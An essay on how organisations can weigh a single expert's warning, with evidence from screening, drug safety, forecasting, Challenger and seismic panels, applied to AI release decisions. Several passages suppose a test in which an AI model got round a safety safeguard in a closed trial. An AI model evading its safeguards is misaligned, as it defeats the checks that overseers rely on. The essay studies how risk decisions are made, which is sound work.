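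Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, audited an English service that sends disagreements between two readers to a third. The third readers considered 5,635 disagreements and sent 27% of the women for assessment, and 8.4% of those assessed had cancer. These proportions are close to the Norwegian ones, but the 128 cancers found this way made up only 3.6% of the service's total, against 23% in Norway. Requiring both readers to agree would therefore have missed a far smaller share of cancers in the English service, so a company can't use Norway's 23% to estimate the share of correct warnings its own panel would miss under a corroboration rule.

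### Single case reports in drug safety

A doctor who suspects that a new drug has harmed a patient may be the only person who has seen the reaction. Doctors often publish such suspicions as short case reports. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced how doctors discovered 18 important adverse reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report of this kind. Because the study included only reactions already known to be real, it can't show how many anecdotal reports were wrong.

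For *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) collected every first report of a suspected reaction published in four leading medical journals in 1963 and checked 18 years later whether they had been borne out. Of the 47 anecdotal reports, 28 were convincing from the start and 19 needed verification. Other researchers later verified seven of those 19, so Venning counted 35 of the 47 reports (74%) as clearly correct.

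That figure is less impressive than it sounds because Venning accepted the 28 convincing reports on the strength of the original accounts, without looking for later confirmation. Venning checked only the 19 doubtful reports against outside evidence, and just 37% of them held up. Venning concluded that regulators should not act on unconvincing anecdotes and needed criteria for distinguishing them from convincing ones.

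Under the proposed criteria, the most persuasive evidence a report can contain is rechallenge, in which the patient takes the drug again and the reaction returns. A report is also convincing if the reaction follows from the drug's known pharmacology, starts immediately, occurs where the drug was applied, or is already known from another form of the same drug. Repeated reports count as evidence when the event is very rare. For example, five patients developed Fanconi syndrome, an unusual kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Both the disorder and the exposure are so uncommon that coincidence was hard to believe.

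Otherwise, the number of patients mattered little. Fifteen of the 28 convincing reports described a single patient, so a rule requiring a second case would have excluded more than half of them.

Corroboration was also slow. One of the doubtful reports linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. Researchers first verified the link seven years later, but it was not generally accepted until controlled studies confirmed it 13 years after the report. The report could not have met Venning's test for a convincing anecdote, because heart attacks are common and any single case might be a coincidence. Venning said that a serious suspicion of this kind needs a prompt study.

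Some of the 12 reports that nobody verified may have been true as well. Eight concerned rare disorders for which Venning found no further published reports with the same drug, although doctors had sent the UK health department a few unvalidated reports about one of them. The drugs may not have caused these disorders, or may have caused them extremely rarely. The other four reports concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women taking the pill, for which further anecdotes prove very little. Heeding a warning can also make it impossible to verify. The antidepressant phenoxypropazine left the market because of suspected liver damage, so there were no new patients in whom to check. Venning classed that report as convincing because related drugs had damaged people's livers.

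### Alarms that nobody checks

Later studies found much lower rates of confirmation. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, took 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997 and looked for follow-up studies up to 2003. Controlled studies supported only three, and nobody had evaluated 52 of the 63 in detail. One reference book nevertheless added 15 of the suspected reactions and another added seven, although only one of the added reactions in each book had been confirmed.

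Loke and colleagues concluded that published case reports are of limited value because hardly anyone investigates them. Russmann (2006), a clinical pharmacologist, objected in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do* that they efficiently generate signals. He has a point, since it seems odd to fault the reports because nobody followed them up. But a signal is of little use to patients if no one acts on it or rules it out.

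Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, searched for follow-up of 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs and found no confirming studies. One cohort study had tested a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage and found no association. Other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times without testing their findings.

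These 56 signals were statistical patterns, not single reports. Researchers had searched large databases for drugs whose reports mentioned a particular problem unusually often, normally requiring at least three cases. Loke and colleagues point out that the databases are free, that online calculators give a result within seconds and that a researcher can run hundreds of comparisons until one produces a signal. Raising an alarm now takes very little time or money, but a proper study to check it is as expensive as ever.

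The surveys measure how often anyone checked a published warning, so their results are not false-alarm rates of 95% or 100%. An unchecked warning is neither a false alarm nor a confirmed risk, and some of the newer signals had had only a couple of years to be followed up. The low rates of follow-up are still discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing a warning will prompt others to check it.

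### Events that deserve attention after one report

The European Medicines Agency, which oversees medicines in the EU, keeps a list of designated medical events so that serious warnings aren't overlooked among other reports. These events are inherently serious conditions that are often caused by medicines. The agency's *Signal management* page calls the list a safety net. Reviewers use it to pick out reports that deserve special attention, whether or not they meet the statistical criteria for a signal. In principle, a single report of a listed event can prompt a closer look.

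The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for industry *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005) states more directly that even one well-documented case report can count as a safety signal, particularly if the reaction returned on rechallenge or the event is extremely rare in people not taking the drug. Venning also accepted rechallenge as evidence, but counted rarity only when the rare event had happened repeatedly.

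The European list may not have changed much in practice. Among some 4,500 signals that regulators and researchers communicated between 1986 and 2020, those about listed events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other events, and both kinds typically emerged nine or ten years after the first report. Signals supported by very complete reports took only two or three years. Good documentation may not be the cause, since obvious dangers may be both quicker to detect and easier to document, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a lone reporter should spend her time making her report complete.

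### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of early action often say that regulators who act before they have proof will waste money on risks that don't exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) tested this by collecting 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency, later reviewed the same cases. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

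| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

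The other three genuine cases were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 to guard against losses from a blight that did much less damage than expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

This result depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, and vaccination rates in the UK fell because of it, yet it doesn't count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. The definition also leaves out overreactions to small but real risks, which are much of what the critics complain about. It is also very hard to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.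 By that standard, most false alarms will stay in the unsettled category permanently.

Some of the verdicts are open to dispute too. The list classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA regards it as generally safe. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in 2007 that the criteria could label a risk real without any demonstrated harm. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could do so.

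Most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from a handful of works, largely by critics of regulation, who had every reason to pick their best examples. But 28 of the critics' examples turned out to be real risks, which counts against them. A collection of disputed cases still can't give a rate of false alarms, because nobody knows how many warnings regulators received or acted on. Hansen and Tickner also describe how courts, cost-benefit rules and industry pressure slow regulators down before they act. Few false alarms would get through such a process even if most of the original warnings were wrong, so we can infer little from four false alarms in 88 cases about how often a lone warning is right.

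### What the swine flu alarm cost

The 1976 swine flu case shows how expensive a false alarm can be when a government acts on it nationwide. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain similar to the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The pandemic never came. According to Hansen and Tickner, federal, state and local agencies spent over $120 million on the programme, and the lawsuits that followed probably cost the government another $100 million.

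The decision may have been reasonable at the time. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. The $135 million was under 4% of that cost, so even a modest chance of another pandemic could have justified the spending if the vaccine was effective and safe.

One member of the government's advisory committee on vaccines suggested an option between vaccinating everyone and doing nothing, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. That was a serious objection, since only about half the available doses had been used in 1957. The minutes show that the committee as a whole never really discussed the idea. Stockpiling would have saved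 none of the money spent on making the vaccine, but it would have avoided the injuries and lawsuits. The lone dissenter in this case warned against overreacting, so a panel that listened only to dissenters more alarmed than the rest would have missed him.

### Whether people stop listening

False alarms may also do harm later by leading people to ignore a real warning. Tornadoes are a good test of this because about three quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

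Surveys of residents have given mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take protective action. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed over 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no such relationship. Both teams found that people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Residents seem unlikely to lose trust because of a rate they don't know, although a few memorable false alarms might affect them. Simmons and Sutter's data on deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their statistics did not account for.

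The effect of false alarms also varies in other fields. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders and then struck elsewhere. They found that the false alarms had played little part in people's later decisions. Noel Brewer and colleagues reviewed what women did after a false alarm from a mammogram. American women who had had a false alarm were slightly more likely to come back for their next screening than those who had not, European women were about as likely, and Canadian women were less likely.

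A company's managers may be more like hospital doctors, who receive warnings all day. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit is dangerous when an important alert looks like all the others. In the earlier example, letting any of five reviewers start an inquiry meant investigating 41% of safe models, so managers would get used to inquiries that find nothing.

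Stating the probability that a warning is right can help. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided whether to salt a town's roads against frost. They followed advice less when it had produced more false alarms, though the effect was modest. Giving them the probability of frost improved their decisions. A manager who is told that a warning has a 6% chance of being right has no reason to feel deceived when it turns out to be wrong.

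### How far these records apply to AI

Norway could calculate that its rule produced 12 false alarms for each extra cancer found because it had thousands of cancers to count. About eight in every 1,000 women had a cancer that the programme found or that appeared within two years, and the radiologists learned the outcome soon enough to adjust. Nobody has a base rate like this for AI catastrophes, so the Norwegian ratio can't be converted into a number of delayed releases per catastrophe, and a company that sets its threshold by analogy with breast screening is guessing.

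The two radiologists also had the same images, whereas the tenth expert's nine colleagues did not see her trial, so she is closer to the doctor with one strange case. Venning's criteria fit her case quite well. Running the trial again is a form of rechallenge, and unlike giving a patient a suspect drug for a second time, it can be done without putting anyone at risk if the model stays in a closed test environment. Her explanation of how the model got round the safeguard corresponds to the pharmacological explanation of a drug reaction. Her 60% estimate has no equivalent in a case report, and nothing in the drug records suggests that someone who correctly reports a reaction is also good at estimating how many people it will kill.

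A screening programme can operate with a known rate of misses because each miss, however terrible, harms one woman, and staff can still learn from it. An AI catastrophe might not allow a second attempt, so checks that take little time or money are more attractive than they are in medicine. The higher stakes do not make every alarm credible, and drug safety shows what happens when alarms multiply and no one is responsible for checking them.

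Smaller AI failures do recur. A company that tests dozens of models will see many safeguards fail, and it could record who flagged each problem, who dismissed it and what happened afterwards, as Norway does. After a few years it would know how often warnings from a single reviewer were right about ordinary failures. But a reviewer with a good record on those might still be no better than anyone else at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

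## How often outlying forecasters turn out to be right

Economists who publish regular forecasts leave a record that AI risk panels lack, so researchers can check whose forecasts differed from the rest and what happened next. Denrell and Fang did this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of about 50 economists. According to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), they studied forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined a forecast as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average. They then compared each economist's record of correct extreme forecasts with their overall accuracy.

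In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) told an interviewer that the economists who had correctly called the most extreme outcomes were worse forecasters in general. The analyst who made the most such calls, six, had the worst record of all, with forecasts that were off by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who foresaw a rise in inflation. Sohn credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

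Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who overreact to signals predict extreme outcomes more often, and some of those predictions come true.

Suppose extreme events happen in 5% of years. A careful forecaster predicts an extreme event in 1% of years and is right half the time, so she correctly predicts one about once in 200 years. A reckless forecaster predicts one in half of all years, chosen at random, and is right about once in 40 years. If the two types are equally common, five out of six people who have just called an extreme event correctly are reckless. The next extreme warning from someone with one success has about a 5% chance of being right, hardly better than the base rate. A second success would make it even more likely that the forecaster is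 reckless.

The economists' data still leave open the possibility that bold warnings are useful. Overall accuracy mostly reflects ordinary periods, when forecasts far from the average usually score poorly. The analyst with six correct calls also had the highest proportion of accurate extreme forecasts, so his forecasts may have been tolerable in unusual times even if they were terrible in normal ones. FT Alphaville adds that the consensus tends to miss even ordinary recessions. It also defends the economist Nouriel Roubini's 2006 warning about the American housing market because the argument was cogent and would have been worth hearing even if he had misjudged the recession's severity.

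### Judging forecasters after a disaster

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show why this rewards the wrong people. The simulation drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance. Another had the same information but added two and a half standard deviations to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the exaggerator. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

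*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if they know that people will check their work only after a catastrophe. Fear of punishment can also lead them to exaggerate. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over their failure to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists were eventually cleared, but an adviser who remembered the case might well prefer raising a false alarm to failing to warn.

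Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted rather than by what happened. A company could list every occasion on which the tenth expert gave a probability of at least 50% and count how many of those events occurred. The count would then include failed warnings that people have forgotten. But this method needs a fair number of warnings on questions with known answers, and a careful reviewer may have given only two or three in her career.

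### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Without a record of outcomes, a company can still see how often its experts agree with each other. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show that this is more informative than it sounds. Suppose a person who is right with probability $p_i$ answers the same yes-or-no questions as a colleague who is right with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, the expected share of agreement is

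$$E(S_i) = p_i\,p + (1-p_i)(1-p)$$

More accurate forecasters agree more often with a colleague who is usually right. If the colleague is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with him on 74% of questions, while someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with him on only 56%.

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agreed more with others were also more accurate. They studied 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, 90 forecasters of geopolitical events and 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. The correlation between people's accuracy and their average agreement with others was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 in the other groups. Poor judges went wrong in many different ways, so their answers varied more than those of good judges.

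This counts against forecasters who often dissent, but only if the group is right more often than not. If the colleague in the example is right only 30% of the time, the 90% forecaster agrees with him on 34% of questions and the 60% forecaster on 46%, so the more accurate forecaster dissents more often. Kurvers and colleagues found no link between high agreement and high accuracy on what they call "wicked" cases, in which most people are wrong. They also warn that the rule can fail when errors are more closely correlated in some subgroups than in others. Nobody knows whether the average AI expert does better than chance at recognising what would lead to a catastrophe.

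How often an expert agrees with her colleagues over many questions is also evidence about her, though not about any single answer she gives. The company has some reason to discount the tenth expert if she has disagreed with her colleagues about every model for three years. If she normally agrees with them and has disagreed only once, her past agreement counts in her favour. Kurvers and colleagues did not test one-off disagreements, but their reasoning suggests this conclusion.

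A dissenter's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people after they had answered questions and took the more confident person's answer. These answers were more accurate than those of the better member of the pair when most people were right, but less accurate when most were wrong. This happened because people feel confident about answers that others share, whether or not the answers are correct.

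### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find a correct minority without using anyone's past record. Each person answers a question and then predicts how many others will give each answer. The organiser averages the predictions and chooses the answer that was more common than people predicted, even if most people rejected it.

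Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, give an example. Most people think that Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles, but it is about 86 miles further west. Suppose 30% of a group know this, and also know that few others do, so they predict that 15% will say "west". The other 70% predict that only 10% will say it. The average prediction is

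$$0.3 \times 15\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 11.5\%$$

In fact 30% said "west", so it is surprisingly popular, and the method correctly selects it.

The theory behind this method compares two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and one where it is not. Prelec and colleagues suppose that 90% of people would call it the capital in the first world and 60% would in the second. People who know both figures but are unsure about the capital will predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The capital is Harrisburg, so the actual share is 60%. Because fewer people say "yes" than predicted, the method selects "no".

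Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The most relevant test for rare risks involved the prices of artworks. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote in effect counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth over $30,000, but the panel's majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%, so one expert in ten would still not have been enough.

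The gains have been much smaller for events that have not happened yet. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) ran an early test on 256 American football games in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, but a coding error led them to publish a correction to the results for fans who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Rutchick and colleagues then ran three tests with people who had scored well on a knowledge quiz or belonged to a well-informed group. The last column of the table gives the share of correct predictions by the statistics website FiveThirtyEight.

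| Events predicted | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| 110 US election races | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| 465 basketball games | 66% | 67% | 68% |

These differences amount to a handful of games and races and could easily be luck. When Rutchick and colleagues included the students who knew less about football, the method did slightly worse than a majority vote. The method also does worse than a majority vote at combining the answers of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tries to explain and correct this.

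The method is close to useless for the company's panel of ten. Suppose the organisers ask whether the risk is above 5%, and only the tenth expert says yes. If the other nine predict that nobody will say yes and she predicts that 10% will, the average prediction is 1%. The actual share is 10%, so the method selects her answer. If the nine expect one dissenter and she expects two, the average prediction is 11%, and the method selects theirs. The result depends on whether the nine expected somebody to disagree, and it would be the same if she had misread the question. The nine's predictions also could not reflect a trial they had not seen.

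Prelec and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method can be used on questions with no checkable answer. They also say that it finds the best answer given the panel's evidence, which may be the wrong answer if that evidence is incomplete. People can also misjudge their colleagues' views for reasons unrelated to which answer is right. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked AI experts about the chance of digital minds by 2040. On average, they predicted that their group's median would be 32%, but it was 50%. By the method's logic, this gap favours the higher answers, but the experts may just have been wrong about who was taking the survey.

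Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* argues that people who want contrarian truths need something closer to a prediction market, where traders profit from being right when others are wrong. Such a market works for elections, but a trader who correctly bets on an AI catastrophe may not survive to collect the winnings.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of whether disagreeing forecasters can persuade each other about AI risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 89 experts, most of them specialists in the risks concerned. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

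The two groups differed most about AI. The domain experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed, even though the organisers paid participants to persuade each other. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. This is only weak evidence for the superforecasters' view, because predicting what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

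By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
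| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Anyone who had predicted much faster progress than either group in 2022 would have beaten them both on all four questions.

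Experts who expect rapid change are not reliably right. Climate experts also expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

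Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, but it would fail to predict any catastrophe.

### Whether the outliers on AI progress did better

More recent results are less favorable to people who expect very fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were outliers as a group. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

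Their median forecast was nearly exact on two tests. They forecast that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 40%, and it was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which measures machine-learning research, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They were too low on cybersecurity tasks, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%, and too high on a software engineering test, where they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. Their biggest miss was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they forecast at $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

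A forecaster who expected faster progress than the median would have done better on cybersecurity and revenue but worse on software engineering. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later. Some of the most extreme answers were mistakes. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest score the tasks allow, and Epoch AI suspects they had not considered whether there was a maximum.

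Expecting faster progress than most forecasters did was thus an advantage in 2022 but not clearly one three years later, perhaps because the median forecaster had also come to expect faster progress. These comparisons are between large groups on a few questions, so they cannot show how often a single outlier is right.

### Fast progress and catastrophe

Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores would not show that a forecaster is right about catastrophe. In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

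The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", an outcome between a test score and a disaster. Respondents gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Under OpenAI's framework, a model could receive the higher rating for giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Forecasters who had put the chance at 90% were right about what the models could do. Their success doesn't show how likely anyone is to use that help, or whether safeguards will stop them.

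A panel can keep these questions apart by splitting its estimate into two parts. Suppose each of the nine experts reached 1% by assuming a 10% chance that the model has some dangerous ability, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. If tests then show that it has the ability, the nine should raise their estimates to 10%. That is above the company's 5% limit, so the release would stop even if nobody accepted the tenth expert's 60%. The remaining disagreement would be about whether the safeguards hold, and her trial is better evidence on that than anyone's record of predicting AI progress.

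## Overruled warnings and the dissent procedures that followed

A trial like the tenth expert's can change a decision only if the person deciding hears about it. Official inquiries into past disasters are a good source on how warnings fail to reach decision-makers, because investigators can ask everyone involved what they knew and whom they told. Several organisations also rewrote their rules on dissent after such inquiries.

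### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for Cape Canaveral worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and NASA knew that a failed seal could destroy the shuttle. The O-rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F.

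Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had inspected the boosters from that earlier flight. Hot gas had got past the first of two rubber rings in one joint and blackened the grease around nearly a third of the circumference. He thought the cold had hardened the rubber and made it seal too slowly. That evening Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA on a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F.

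The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard testimony that managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, then disputed the recommendation. One said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The managers pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and that rings had sealed at 30°F in a test rig. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, though he had been trying to get better data on cold rubber since October.

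Thiokol's managers then left the call for what was meant to be five minutes and returned after thirty. During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again but gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

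Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that the boosters were ready. The night before the Challenger launch, he was instead trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong anyway, because five of the seals held. Helmer's Delphi rules put a milder burden of proof on anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half.

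Senior managers also heard little or nothing of the warning. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. His booster manager telephoned the head of the shuttle programme late that evening to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At five in the morning, Marshall's director heard that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather and that the two sides had resolved it. He later testified that he would certainly have taken a different view had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, compared the episode to arguing with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and thought someone should at least mention such an argument to the pilot.

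Boisjoly was not a lone dissenter, though people often remember him as one. Thiokol's first recommendation was unanimous as far as he knew, and he could not recall any of the roughly ten engineers at the private discussion speaking in favour of launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Cape, was meanwhile arguing for a delay there. The warning would have passed a rule requiring a second or even a fifth person to agree. It failed because the people who heard it could close the question without having to tell anyone above them.

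People also misread the engineers' silence. Before the conference ended, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The engineers had just watched their own managers overrule them, so their silence was almost no evidence that they had changed their minds.

### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA redesigned the joint after the accident and set up a new safety office, but its present dissent process came out of the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on its return from orbit in 2003. During the flight, engineers had asked for pictures of a possibly damaged wing, but managers had not obtained them. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) trace the agency's "technical authorities" to the recommendations of the board that investigated the loss. These authorities are senior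 specialists in engineering, safety and health who oversee a project but do not depend on it for funding.

Anyone at NASA can file a formal dissent against a decision if they think it is important enough for higher management to review and not in the agency's best interests. The dissenter notifies a technical authority. Both sides agree on a description of the dispute, each sets out its view of the risks, and they identify exactly where they differ. A manager then decides. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA. The agency forbids retribution.

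This would have taken the decision to escalate away from Reinartz. But Hyde and colleagues also describe the process as data-driven and expect the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument, which is what Boisjoly's critics demanded of him. An engineer who has seen soot on one cold flight and lacks the money to test more rubber could still lose at every level. The seminar also describes the problem of disputes that drag on because somebody still strongly disagrees with an accepted risk but has never filed a dissent, which suggests that people remain reluctant to file.

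A second safeguard applies even when no one dares to object. NASA's governance handbook (2023) requires a technical authority to formally agree before a project accepts a safety risk. When lives are at stake, the people taking the risk or their representative must also agree, which in 1986 would have meant asking the astronauts.

### The fifth ground-motion expert

The Thiokol engineers had a result that managers could examine. In an American earthquake study in the 1980s, one expert was a true outlier, but his answer did not rest on any single observation that others could check.

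The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, needed to know how likely strong shaking was at plants in the eastern half of the country. Large earthquakes are rare there, so records provide little evidence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory consulted panels of experts, including five on ground motion (how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance). The electricity industry's research institute ran a rival study using teams of earth scientists. The NRC later noted that the two studies differed significantly, both in individual experts' assessments and in the mean hazard.

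One of Livermore's five experts, known in its reports as expert 5, used a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the other four experts' models did. One high answer can dominate a mean, as it did on the company's panel. If four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at a site at 1 in 100,000 and the fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the other four's figure. Livermore published its results both with and without expert 5. When it consulted its experts again in the early 1990s, the estimates fell and came closer to the industry's. In its 1997 guidance for siting reactors, the NRC used the median hazard, on which the two studies had differed much less than on the mean.

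The NRC, the Department of Energy and the industry also paid for a committee to work out how such studies should handle experts. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) deliberated for four years. In the committee's 1997 report, *Recommendations for PSHA*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues blamed many of the problems with earlier studies on procedure more than on seismology. Their journal summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998), explains that sparse data often allow several interpretations and that the resulting disputes had extended to what shaking a plant should be designed for.

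SSHAC responded by changing the experts' job. An expert who has spent twenty years developing a model naturally argues for it. Under the guidelines he may present it as a proponent, but he must then act as an evaluator and weigh every credible model, including his rivals'. A technical facilitator runs workshops where the experts see the same data and challenge each other. The study's final distribution should represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if it had done the same work.

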